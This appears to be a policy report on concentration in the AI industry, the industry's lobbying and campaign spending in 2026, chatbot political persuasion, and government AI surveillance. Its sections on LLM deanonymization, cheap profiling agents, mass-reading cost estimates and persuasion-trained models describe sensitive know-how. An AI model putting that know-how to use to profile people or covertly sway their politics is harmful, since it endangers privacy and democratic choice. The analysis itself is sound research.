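AI services have become much cheaper to use, while the chips behind them have become more expensive to rent. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2026 that the price of tokens, the units in which AI services measure text, had fallen by nearly 60% since May. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate. Rents for its newer B300 chips had risen by more than 60% since their introduction.

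Falling token prices suggest that developers have limited power over their customers, but do not show that developers' profits are shrinking. Anthropic reported that a lower price and greater efficiency made tasks about 40% cheaper with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, and that the company had preserved its margins. Even a monopolist would usually lower its prices somewhat if its costs fell. Falling prices, frequent new models and short leads together are stronger evidence of competition than any one of them alone.

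Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices, because any cloud company with enough compute can offer them. The model-sharing site Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026, according to Xu and colleagues, though this does not measure how much people use them. This competition depends on developers continuing to publish their weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark in April 2026. Developers cannot take back weights they have already released, though older models become less useful as the best ones improve.

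FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in August 2026 that competition between AI models was "pretty ferocious", and pointed to new releases almost every week. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he was more worried about chips, energy and construction, where existing monopolies could squeeze AI developers or a company could buy control of a chokepoint. When asked whether four or five major developers were enough, he declined to give a number but said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling.

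The rising costs Korinek and Vipra describe are compatible with Ferguson's view, because matching last year's best model can become cheaper while building next year's becomes more expensive. Ferguson's view is therefore more reassuring for customers who are happy with a model slightly behind the best.

Competition between AI models also depends more on who supplies the developers' inputs than the number of developers suggests. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Together with Microsoft, they sell it compute, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic has several suppliers, but a smaller developer that depended on one cloud company would have much less protection if that company decided to favour its own model.

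### Whether Nvidia's customers can leave

JPMorgan's November 2026 estimate of Nvidia's share of future computing deals with leading AI developers was originally 39%. Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan has lowered it to 28%. This is a share of the electrical capacity in announced deals for 2026 or later. NDTV Profit compared the original estimate with a figure of more than 80% for 2023–2025, but that figure appears to be Nvidia's 83% share of AI chip revenue, so the gap between it and the 28% doesn't show how far Nvidia's share has fallen.

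Nvidia's 28% share of the announced capacity is still useful evidence of what its largest customers plan to do. Custom chips developed with Broadcom account for 23%, AMD's chips for 18%, Amazon's for 16%, Google's for 14% and the start-up Cerebras's for 2%. The announced capacity would score about 2,060 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is far below the score of about 4,600 for computing power shipped between April and June 2026 but still above the US threshold of 1,800. The two scores use different units, and some of the announced data centres may never open.

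Software has been one of the main obstacles to leaving Nvidia. Many developers write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, and moving to another company's chips can take months of engineering. An unnamed AI developer told JPMorgan that a year earlier it had needed six to 12 months to get models running on AMD's chips, and that it now needed three days because its own AI did much of the work. This is a single account from a company with unusually good AI and engineers. If other companies can do the same, AI will have removed much of the difficulty of switching that protects Nvidia's lead in AI chips.

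Nvidia remains very profitable in the meantime. In 2023–2025 it kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for production, research and other operating costs. This is better evidence of market power than Anthropic's 85 cents, which is measured before research and most other costs. After those costs, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, despite a profit in the second quarter.

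Even companies with their own chips still buy Nvidia's. Google and Microsoft both run its new Rubin systems, and the investment strategist Anna Wu, cited by Hindustan Times, thinks Google's chips cannot replace Nvidia's for every purpose. Nvidia also helps some customers pay, and a company that needs its backing to get a data centre built is in a poor position to choose another supplier. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including up to $105 billion for one campus in Ohio where OpenAI plans to rent space for Nvidia's hardware.

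### How durable a lead is at each layer

The most durable lead is in chip manufacturing. More competition between chip designers does little to weaken TSMC, which supplies both Nvidia and its rivals. AI that makes it easier to move software between different companies' chips doesn't speed up the building of new factories.

Nvidia has market power in chip design today, but its power over its largest customers is weakening because they can afford to develop their own chips or adapt their software to AMD's. Smaller customers, who can do neither as easily, may depend on Nvidia for longer.

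Cloud companies owe much of their current pricing power to the shortage of chips. That power should weaken if supply catches up with demand, since customers can choose between several large providers. Exclusive contracts and investments in AI developers could make it last longer by tying customers to one provider.

The evidence for a lasting lead is weakest for AI models, where new competitors have entered quickly and prices have fallen sharply. The greatest threat to competition among model developers is the cost of keeping up with the best models. If that cost grows faster than revenue, the market may support only two or three leading developers, even if none of them can lock in its customers.

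For products built on AI models, lasting market power depends a lot on who already has the customers. Zhang and Zhang warn of a "Wrapper Trap", in which general-purpose models become good enough to replace specialised applications. Small software firms could then lose their business to the developers that supply their models. Companies with popular office software or search engines are better protected, and several of them already own large amounts of compute.

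## How economic dominance in AI becomes political influence

Economic dominance becomes political influence when a company uses it to change what governments or voters do. Myers West, in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, argued in early 2024 that the largest AI firms had shown they would use their economic power against policies that threatened their business. A company could exert political influence by funding lobbying and election campaigns, threatening to withdraw services that a government needs, setting rules that others have to follow, or controlling what its chatbots tell people about politics. Rich companies did most of these things long before AI, so it also matters whether AI adds anything.

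### Lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their lobbying quickly from a low base. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reports that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on US federal lobbying in 2025, up nearly 70%, and Anthropic spent $3.1 million, up more than 330%. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent another $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years. Meta spent $5.9 million between July and September, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

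For the same three months, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) adds up the three companies' filings and gets $5.79 million. It attributes the gap to differences in how the companies account for lobbying. Either total is tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic spent about two cents on lobbying for every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, so it could afford to spend many times more.

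Broader counts give much larger numbers but include companies that do not develop AI. Sludge (2026) reports that Public Citizen, a US campaign group, counted 1,672 lobbyists working on AI in 2022 and 6,110 in 2025. Corporations and their trade groups made up 91 of the 100 biggest employers of these lobbyists. Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, was among the largest of these employers. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

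The European Union offers a better test of whether lobbying changes laws, which none of these figures shows. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) cites an estimate by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, that the technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, over 50% more than four years earlier. The same groups then examined the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, article by article. Their report, *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), traces its proposals to lobbying by large technology companies. The part on AI took effect in July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in *The National Law Review*.

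The companies got more time to comply. The Commission's proposal matched what they had asked for, but that doesn't establish that lobbying was the cause, since the US government was also pressing the Commission to change its rules.

### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

AI money reached the US midterm elections of November 2026 mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant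 backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

In the midterms, the side asking for AI regulation outspent its opponents. Public First, which supports regulation, spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future, which opposed it, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The crypto industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts him among the biggest losers of election night.

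The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally. Other politicians may still have taken the race as a warning that regulating AI could hurt their own campaigns.

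After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. The group then stayed out of most close races. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

Hashim judges that the industry's groups did poorly in November. Of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, 41 won, against 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its help. Close races are more informative, and the table shows some of those listed in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

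| Race | Supporter | Candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group | Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.80 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $0.59 million | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $0.26 million | Won |
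| Florida, 25th District | Public First | Scott Singer (Republican) | $0.86 million | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $0.27 million | Won |

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and most of the Republicans that either network supported in close races lost. Party therefore explains these results at least as well as AI money does. In South Carolina, the money may even have hurt Graham, since her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

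Winning candidates do not always do what their supporters want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. He later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

The industry's best hope is to block laws, which takes much less support than passing them. A bill has to pass both houses, usually with 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto it. Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a strong AI safety law in early 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious. It says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, but that Congress is far less likely to override state AI laws. If this is right, the industry will avoid most new federal duties but won't get the national rulebook it wanted.

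AI adds little to this kind of influence except more rich donors. According to Sledge, super PACs of this type follow the model of Fairshake, which built a large fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties.

### Governments that depend on a few suppliers

A supplier can put pressure on a government by threatening to leave. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a dispute over Australia's 2021 plan to make platforms pay for news. Facebook blocked Australian news for about a week, and the block also hid the pages of some health departments and emergency services. The government then amended its bill so that a minister had to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it. Parliament passed the law, and Google and Facebook signed deals to pay publishers. When the Treasury reviewed the law in 2022, the government had not applied it to either company,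 so both had avoided compulsory arbitration over the price.

Google's threat to withdraw its search engine from Australia was weaker than it looked because Microsoft publicly supported the law and offered to expand its own search engine, Bing, there. Canada's experience with a similar law, passed in 2023, shows how much depends on what a company would lose by leaving. Meta, which makes little from news, stopped showing it in Canada that August, while Google agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year.

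In a more recent case that involved AI directly, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry in September 2025. *The Guardian* had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft was enforcing its terms of service, not trying to change a law. The same kind of issue later divided the Pentagon and Anthropic. But the newspaper also reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, so even a supplier as large as Microsoft could not stop the surveillance on its own.

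Governments can replace an AI model fairly easily while several developers offer similar ones. The systems around the model are harder to replace because the switching costs include data, security and staff skills (Marciniak, 2026, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*). AI could therefore increase suppliers' leverage as governments build more of their work around it, though the examples of Australia and Canada do not show that this has happened.

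Companies can also threaten to invest elsewhere. Marciniak notes that a few data-centre operators may use enough electricity to affect a region's grid planning while remaining free to build in another place. AI has increased this leverage because its data centres need so much power. It has also made the companies more exposed to local politics. Ohio introduced electricity tariffs to make data centres bear more of the financial risk of new infrastructure. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only required approval for new sites or changed zoning rules.

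### Private rules that work like public ones

Companies also govern people through contracts and technical decisions. Marciniak calls this private governance when the decisions matter to society but the people they affect have little chance to negotiate. Terms of service, for instance, can determine what research people may do with a model, how long the company keeps their data and when it can suspend an account. Marciniak considers the risk to human rights greatest when four conditions hold at once:

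1. The service is important for taking part in economic or social life.
2. The provider is difficult to replace.
3. The provider's decisions are opaque.
4. People have no effective way to get those decisions reviewed.

Suppose OpenAI suspends someone's ChatGPT account for breaking its rules. Few people need ChatGPT to work or deal with public services. Most could switch to a rival chatbot the same day, although a business that had built its product on OpenAI's models might need months. Opacity is more of a problem, because OpenAI publishes its rules but not the details of how it detects violations. Its terms let users appeal, but OpenAI decides the appeal itself. The conditions therefore don't all hold for an ordinary user, mainly because ChatGPT is easy to replace.

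They are more likely to hold for people who never chose the service. A job applicant may need the job, have no say in which AI system the employer uses to screen applications, and get no explanation or review after a rejection. Even the employer may be unable to inspect the system. Marciniak warns that a small group of providers could standardise how employers recruit staff and measure performance. The paper reviews other people's research to explain how such harms could arise and does not estimate how common they are.

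Technical standards can give companies similar influence. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. One company had in effect set a rule for the whole industry. But anyone could use the protocol, which made it easier to switch between models, and Anthropic handed it to a foundation in December 2025.

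Myers West had warned that companies' own forums for setting standards were becoming the real centre of AI governance. A September 2026 White House agreement gives the warning some support. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement morally binding, according to Infobae. The companies still have to obey state and EU laws, and the FTC has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and privacy.

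Banks and app stores set private rules long before AI companies did. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that AI changes the situation because some systems now exercise power themselves. It contrasts the printing press, which only amplified its users' power, with AI systems that screen job applicants and decide on loans with very little human involvement. The argument is conceptual and does not assume that AI is conscious. It is hard to reconcile with a definition of power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, because a screening system usually applies goals that a company or employer chose. AI more clearly increases the scale of private decisions. If thousands of employers buy the same system, an applicant whom it wrongly rejects once may be rejected by all of them.

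### Control over chatbots' political answers

The owner of a chatbot, like the owner of a newspaper, can influence what people learn about politics. One way is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

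Users noticed within hours because the change was clumsy. A slight slant in answers to ordinary political questions would be much harder to detect. A newspaper's readers all see the same text and can criticise it, but each chatbot user sees only their own conversation.

Governments can also impose restrictions. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot avoids questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Open weights make these restrictions easier to undo. In February 2025 the US company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer such questions and published the new version.

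How much this control matters depends on how far a chatbot can change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political issues. It measured agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Talking with GPT-4o moved people about three points further than reading a short message it had written. About 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

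Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it which strategy to use made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who initially disagreed. The methods worked largely by getting models to make more factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate.

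People's opinions of well-known politicians seem harder to change. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had 2,306 Americans talk with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar trials with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters on the opposing side moved by about 10 points.

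People in these trials had agreed to take part, and the model openly argued for one side. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen et al., 2025) accounted for this using two survey experiments with 10,417 people. It estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but found traditional methods much easier to expand.

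The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience, because people come to the chatbot with questions. Concentration matters most in access to such an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so the ability to persuade is not confined to the largest developers, but few companies have an audience of hundreds of millions. The trials do not show how much a subtle slant would change opinion when the user has asked for information and does not expect an argument.

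The Cato Institute is less worried. It argues that AI disinformation disrupted neither the 2024 nor the 2026 US elections and that voters are quite discerning. This is useful evidence about fake and misleading content, but it doesn't help much in judging the effect of slanted answers from a chatbot that people trust. Those answers might affect opinion without anyone recognising them as disinformation.

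### Rival companies and hostile voters

A sceptic could reply that AI companies will resist each other's attempts to gain influence because their interests conflict, and that voters can punish politicians who side with the industry. Much of the evidence from 2026 supports this. The researcher Molly White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight between the super PACs mirrored the commercial competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies had gained very little from their spending across 35 elections. In an NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money.

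Rivalry between AI companies does less to limit their political influence when they want the same thing. Both super PAC networks promote AI and rely largely on technology money, so neither is likely to pay for a campaign against the industry. Infobae reports that OpenAI has lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such sharing could make AI safer, but it could also help the leading developers coordinate. Smaller rivals and customers have much less money to spend on opposing it.

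Voters can respond only to influence they know about. US law makes super PACs disclose their spending, and residents can see a data centre in their town, but a supplier can threaten a minister in private. Employees may notice influence that voters can't see, and those at OpenAI did change Brockman's plans, but they would have less leverage if forecasts that AI will weaken workers' bargaining power are right. Competition between chatbots can limit political slant only if someone compares their answers over time, because users who don't know that an answer is slanted have no reason to switch.

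## How governments and companies watch people with current AI

An organisation that watches people collects data about them, links the records that belong to each person, searches those records, infers things that no single record contains, and acts on the results. Older software already did the collecting and much of the linking. Current AI changes searching and inferring the most, because these steps used to need people who could read, look and reason.

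### Collecting data

Much of the equipment that collects data is older than current AI. The United Kingdom developed automatic licence-plate readers in the mid-1970s for terrorism investigations, according to Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026).

Companies also collect large amounts of data about ordinary people to make money. Shoshana Zuboff named this business surveillance capitalism. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she describes companies that record what people do, keep more data than they need to provide a service, use the surplus to predict behaviour, and sell the predictions, mainly to advertisers.

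Governments can also get personal data from the advertising market. When someone opens a free weather app, the app may automatically auction its advertising space. To attract bids, it sends details such as the phone's location and advertising number to bidders, including those that lose the auction. Data brokers gather these details or buy them from app makers, then sell histories of where each phone has been. Personal data that anyone, including a government agency, can buy from brokers is called commercially available information.

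US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) buys phone-location data from brokers, according to Techdirt's *404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens Of Surveillance Tools* (2026). Biometric Update's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* reports that ICE investigators asked companies in January 2026 what other advertising and location data they could offer.

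AI helps governments and companies collect information about people mainly by making existing material usable. It can transcribe speech in many languages, tell speakers apart and read the text in a photograph. Computers can then search recordings that nobody had time to listen to.

### Linking records to one person

A phone's location history usually comes without a name, but that does little to protect its owner. If the phone spends most nights at one house and most days at one office, a buyer can probably work out whose it is. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two older studies that made the same point without needing a language model. One found that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. The other found that four points in time and space could identify 95% of the people in a set of mobile-phone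 data.

The older methods worked on data in tables and did badly on ordinary writing, such as years of comments under a pseudonym. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could do better. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had publicly linked them to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names and links from the forum accounts, then tried to match each profile to the right account among about 89,000.

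The system used a language model to summarise each account and then picked the 100 accounts most similar to the profile. A second model chose one of the 100 or gave no answer, and a third checked the choice and gave a confidence score. When the researchers accepted only answers confident enough to be right 99% of the time, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, adapted from research on film ratings, found 0.1%.

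Real pseudonymous users would be harder to find. The people in the test had linked their accounts openly, so they may not have been careful about what they wrote, and all of them had an account to find. If most people being searched for had no account on the forum, a much larger share of the matches would be wrong. The system also did much worse when it had only film reviews to compare, matching 2.8% of Reddit users across film forums at the same level of accuracy.

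Investigators want this ability too. Peter Hatch is a senior intelligence official at Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's criminal investigation arm. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says*, he calls matching records to the right person one of the most useful applications of AI. Social media and travel records now give his staff many possible matches for a single suspect. The FBI has used machine learning since March 2025 to build a searchable index of all the records associated with each individual, according to Biometric Update's *FBI plans investigative data consolidation to expand biometric and AI analysis*. The public inventory listing the system does not identify which records go into the index.

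### Searching text and images

A keyword search for "protest" misses a message that suggests meeting at the bridge with signs, but returns messages about a footballer protesting against a red card. A language model can usually classify the first message as relevant and the football ones as irrelevant. It can also search several languages at once and summarise the results.

In MeriTalk's *AI is Saving Federal Agents Months of Work, DHS Official Says*, Hatch describes an HSI investigation that produced terabytes of financial data. AI helped the team organise the data in three days and map transactions, which staff could then check by hand. A team member estimated that this would once have taken three months, and the team's boss said they would not have tried. This is one official's account of one case, but it suggests that AI makes some searches worth doing for the first time, as well as speeding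 up existing ones.

Clearview had built its facial recognition database of billions of faceprints before today's language models became popular. Newer models can also search images by description, so an officer could ask for a red van with a ladder on its roof without knowing the number plate.

### Inferring traits and associations

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post whose writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn", mentions the price of a 34D bra and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. From these details, a language model can infer that the writer is a woman aged 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne. Hook turns are a feature of driving in Melbourne, and *Twin Peaks* first aired in 1990.

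Combining sources can reveal more than any one of them does. Suppose a student posts a conference's acceptance email with their name hidden and says it is for their first paper. They also post about food near campus, and the website shows which city the post came from. If that city has only one university, the conference's public list of papers may be enough to identify the student.

Chen and colleagues built an AI agent that does this kind of detective work. Starting from little more than a name and an employer or university, it searched public websites and assembled a profile in under ten minutes for less than $3. More than 90% of the facts it found were correct, though a profile of 50 facts could still include several false ones. Advertisers' software has guessed people's ages and interests for years, but mostly by sorting them into fixed categories, whereas an agent can research almost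 any question its user asks.

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a statement giving a reason not to let the US military use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance. He wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that powerful AI can assemble such records, which may look harmless individually, into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that analysing bought data in bulk was "never useful before the era of AI".

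That last claim goes too far, because US immigration agencies were buying phone-location data years before ChatGPT existed. They could use it, for instance, to see which phones had been at a particular place. The rest of the argument has better support. The data is on sale, and the experiments by Lermen and Chen show that AI can link and interpret scattered traces cheaply. But the experiments mainly used public writing and profiled far fewer than a million people. They make Amodei's scenario plausible without showing that any government has carried it out.

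### Acting on the result

Software has long been able to alert police when a camera reads a wanted number plate. AI can give police a longer, ranked list of people to look for, but officers still have to question or arrest them.

HSI's recent search for voter fraud shows how this can create a bottleneck. Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* reports that by 1 June 2026 HSI had picked out 26,563 records derived from immigration-service data for further screening. It had processed only 2,290 of them and had sent 1,586 leads to its field offices.

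Companies often need fewer people at this stage, because a lender can reject an applicant, or a shop can change the price it shows a customer, without anyone leaving the office.

### What it would cost to read everything

AI could greatly reduce the cost of reading what people write. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 million people each write 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words, in messages, emails and posts, for a total of a trillion tokens. If a model reads a million tokens for $0.10, reading everything would cost $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year.

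If human analysts did the work and each covered 100 people, the agency would need a million of them. At $50,000 each, they would cost $50 billion a year. They still couldn't read everything, because each would receive about 750,000 words a day, and someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000.

The price of $0.10 is realistic for a small model, since Google charged that much per million input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2025. Reading everything with a more capable model, at $5 per million tokens, would cost $5 million a day. An agency could cut that to $150,000 a day by having the small model read everything and the better one reread the most suspicious 1%.

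The calculation leaves out the cost of getting the text, and getting it could be the hardest part. Many companies hold people's messages, and some can't read them because of end-to-end encryption. An agency would have to buy the text, demand it, intercept it or break into people's devices.

Storage is a smaller problem. A trillion tokens of plain text take up about 4 terabytes, so a trillion tokens a day would take up about 120 terabytes a month. The FBI is considering a system that could take in 1,500 terabytes a month. Video would need far more space than text.

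Investigating people costs more than reading what they write. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 per profile to have an AI agent search the web for the person behind it. At that rate, one search for each of 100 million people would cost $100 million to $400 million, not counting the cost of checking the results or following them up.

### Why most of the people flagged would be innocent

Errors add to the cost because targets are rare. In another hypothetical example, an agency screens 100 million people, 10,000 of whom are targets. Its system detects 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

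| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 99,990 | 99,890,010 | 99,990,000 |

The system flags 109,890 people, and only 9,900 of them, or about 9%, are targets. The false-positive rate is only 0.1%, but it applies to almost 100 million people. The agency would have to cut the rate to 0.01% for about half of the people flagged to be targets.

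A careful agency has to check every flag, which would occupy about 500 investigators for a year if each check takes one working day. Before assigning investigators, it could run a second test on everyone flagged. If that test also detects 99% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it leaves 9,801 targets and about 1,000 innocent people, so 91% of those still flagged are targets. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If both rely on a record that confuses two men with the same name, the second test will probably repeat the first one's error.

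Courts give agencies a reason to be careful. Hatch says HSI may have to disclose its notes, emails and AI outputs when a case goes to trial, so its investigators must be able to verify each step. They also lose time when they follow a false lead, and a false accusation may collapse in court.

An agency that wants to frighten people has less reason to care about errors. It doesn't need to convict anyone, and questioning an innocent person may also scare that person's friends. A mistake then mostly harms the person the agency flagged. But the agency can't ignore errors completely, because people who expect punishment whatever they do have less reason to obey.

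Accurate surveillance can intimidate people too. In January 2026 a Homeland Security Investigations agent created records on eight people who had observed immigration arrests in Maine. The government says he believed they posed potential threats to law enforcement. It has acknowledged that his entry on one of them, Carlyn Williams, led to a border stop in March, according to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. The system identified her correctly, and her experience could discourage others from observing arrests, whatever the agent intended.

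### New York's Domain Awareness System

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) and Microsoft developed the Domain Awareness System to detect terrorist threats. In 2012 the system linked 3,000 street cameras, 100 licence-plate readers and 600 radiation detectors, according to Police Magazine's *NYPD, Microsoft Develop Crime-Fighting Surveillance System* (2012).

New York police now use the Domain Awareness System for everyday work, and every recruit learns to operate it. According to NYPD's *Domain Awareness System* (2026), an officer can search for a person and find information including their arrests, warrants, addresses, vehicles, phone numbers and other people who may be connected to them. The system also brings together emergency calls, plate readings and gunshot detector data. Officers don't need a court order to use it. The NYPD reasons that the system only centralises information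 the department obtained lawfully.

Most of the NYPD system's power comes from linking databases, which older software could do. The NYPD says that the system does not analyse video or recognise faces. But officers can run an arrest photo from it through a separate facial-recognition tool, so the separation limits the police less than it may seem. The department's draft policy also stated that the system did not use AI or machine learning. The NYPD removed that statement after members of the public pointed out that those terms have no standard definitions.

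The NYPD is still expanding the system. It has begun connecting cameras in public housing through a city programme meant to provide internet access, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD turns public housing Internet program into surveillance network*. In February 2026 the police commissioner announced a new version that will send officers in the field real-time alerts from plate readers, drones and other equipment. S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York privacy group, condemned the plan. The NYPD logs every search, but leaves it to its own commanding officers and investigators to look for misuse.

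### Flock's licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety, founded in 2017, runs a network that covers much more of the country. In August 2026 it said it had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 US communities. The cameras were scanning plates more than 20 billion times a month, according to Engadget's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce*. That averages about 70 scans a month for each of the roughly 290 million vehicles registered in the United States. Coverage is uneven. Pew Research Center found 80 Flock cameras per 100,000 residents in Georgia and 10 in New York State.

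Outsiders can't easily check the total number of Flock cameras. Volunteers have mapped about 110,000, and a private researcher has found as many as 175,000. The public agencies that publish details of how they use the cameras list only 39,465.

Flock's network lets police search far beyond their own cameras. *Only a Third of Flock's Surveillance Cameras Appear in Public Agency Records* (de Boer) reports that agencies that disclosed their sharing gave data to a median of 217 other organisations. Flock does not let ICE contract for its data, but the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026) reports that ICE has cooperation agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions and uses such agreements to track some drivers through Flock's cameras.

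Flock also sells drones, video, gunshot detection and AI search software. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of its new revenue now comes from products other than number plate readers.

Even the basic system can do serious harm. Police held a couple at gunpoint in front of their three-year-old granddaughter after a camera mistook the letter O for a zero. Officers have also misused the network deliberately. *The Washington Post* found nearly 50 cases in which officers faced charges or accusations of unauthorised use, many for tracking partners, former partners or relatives. Police say the cameras have helped them find missing people and violent suspects.

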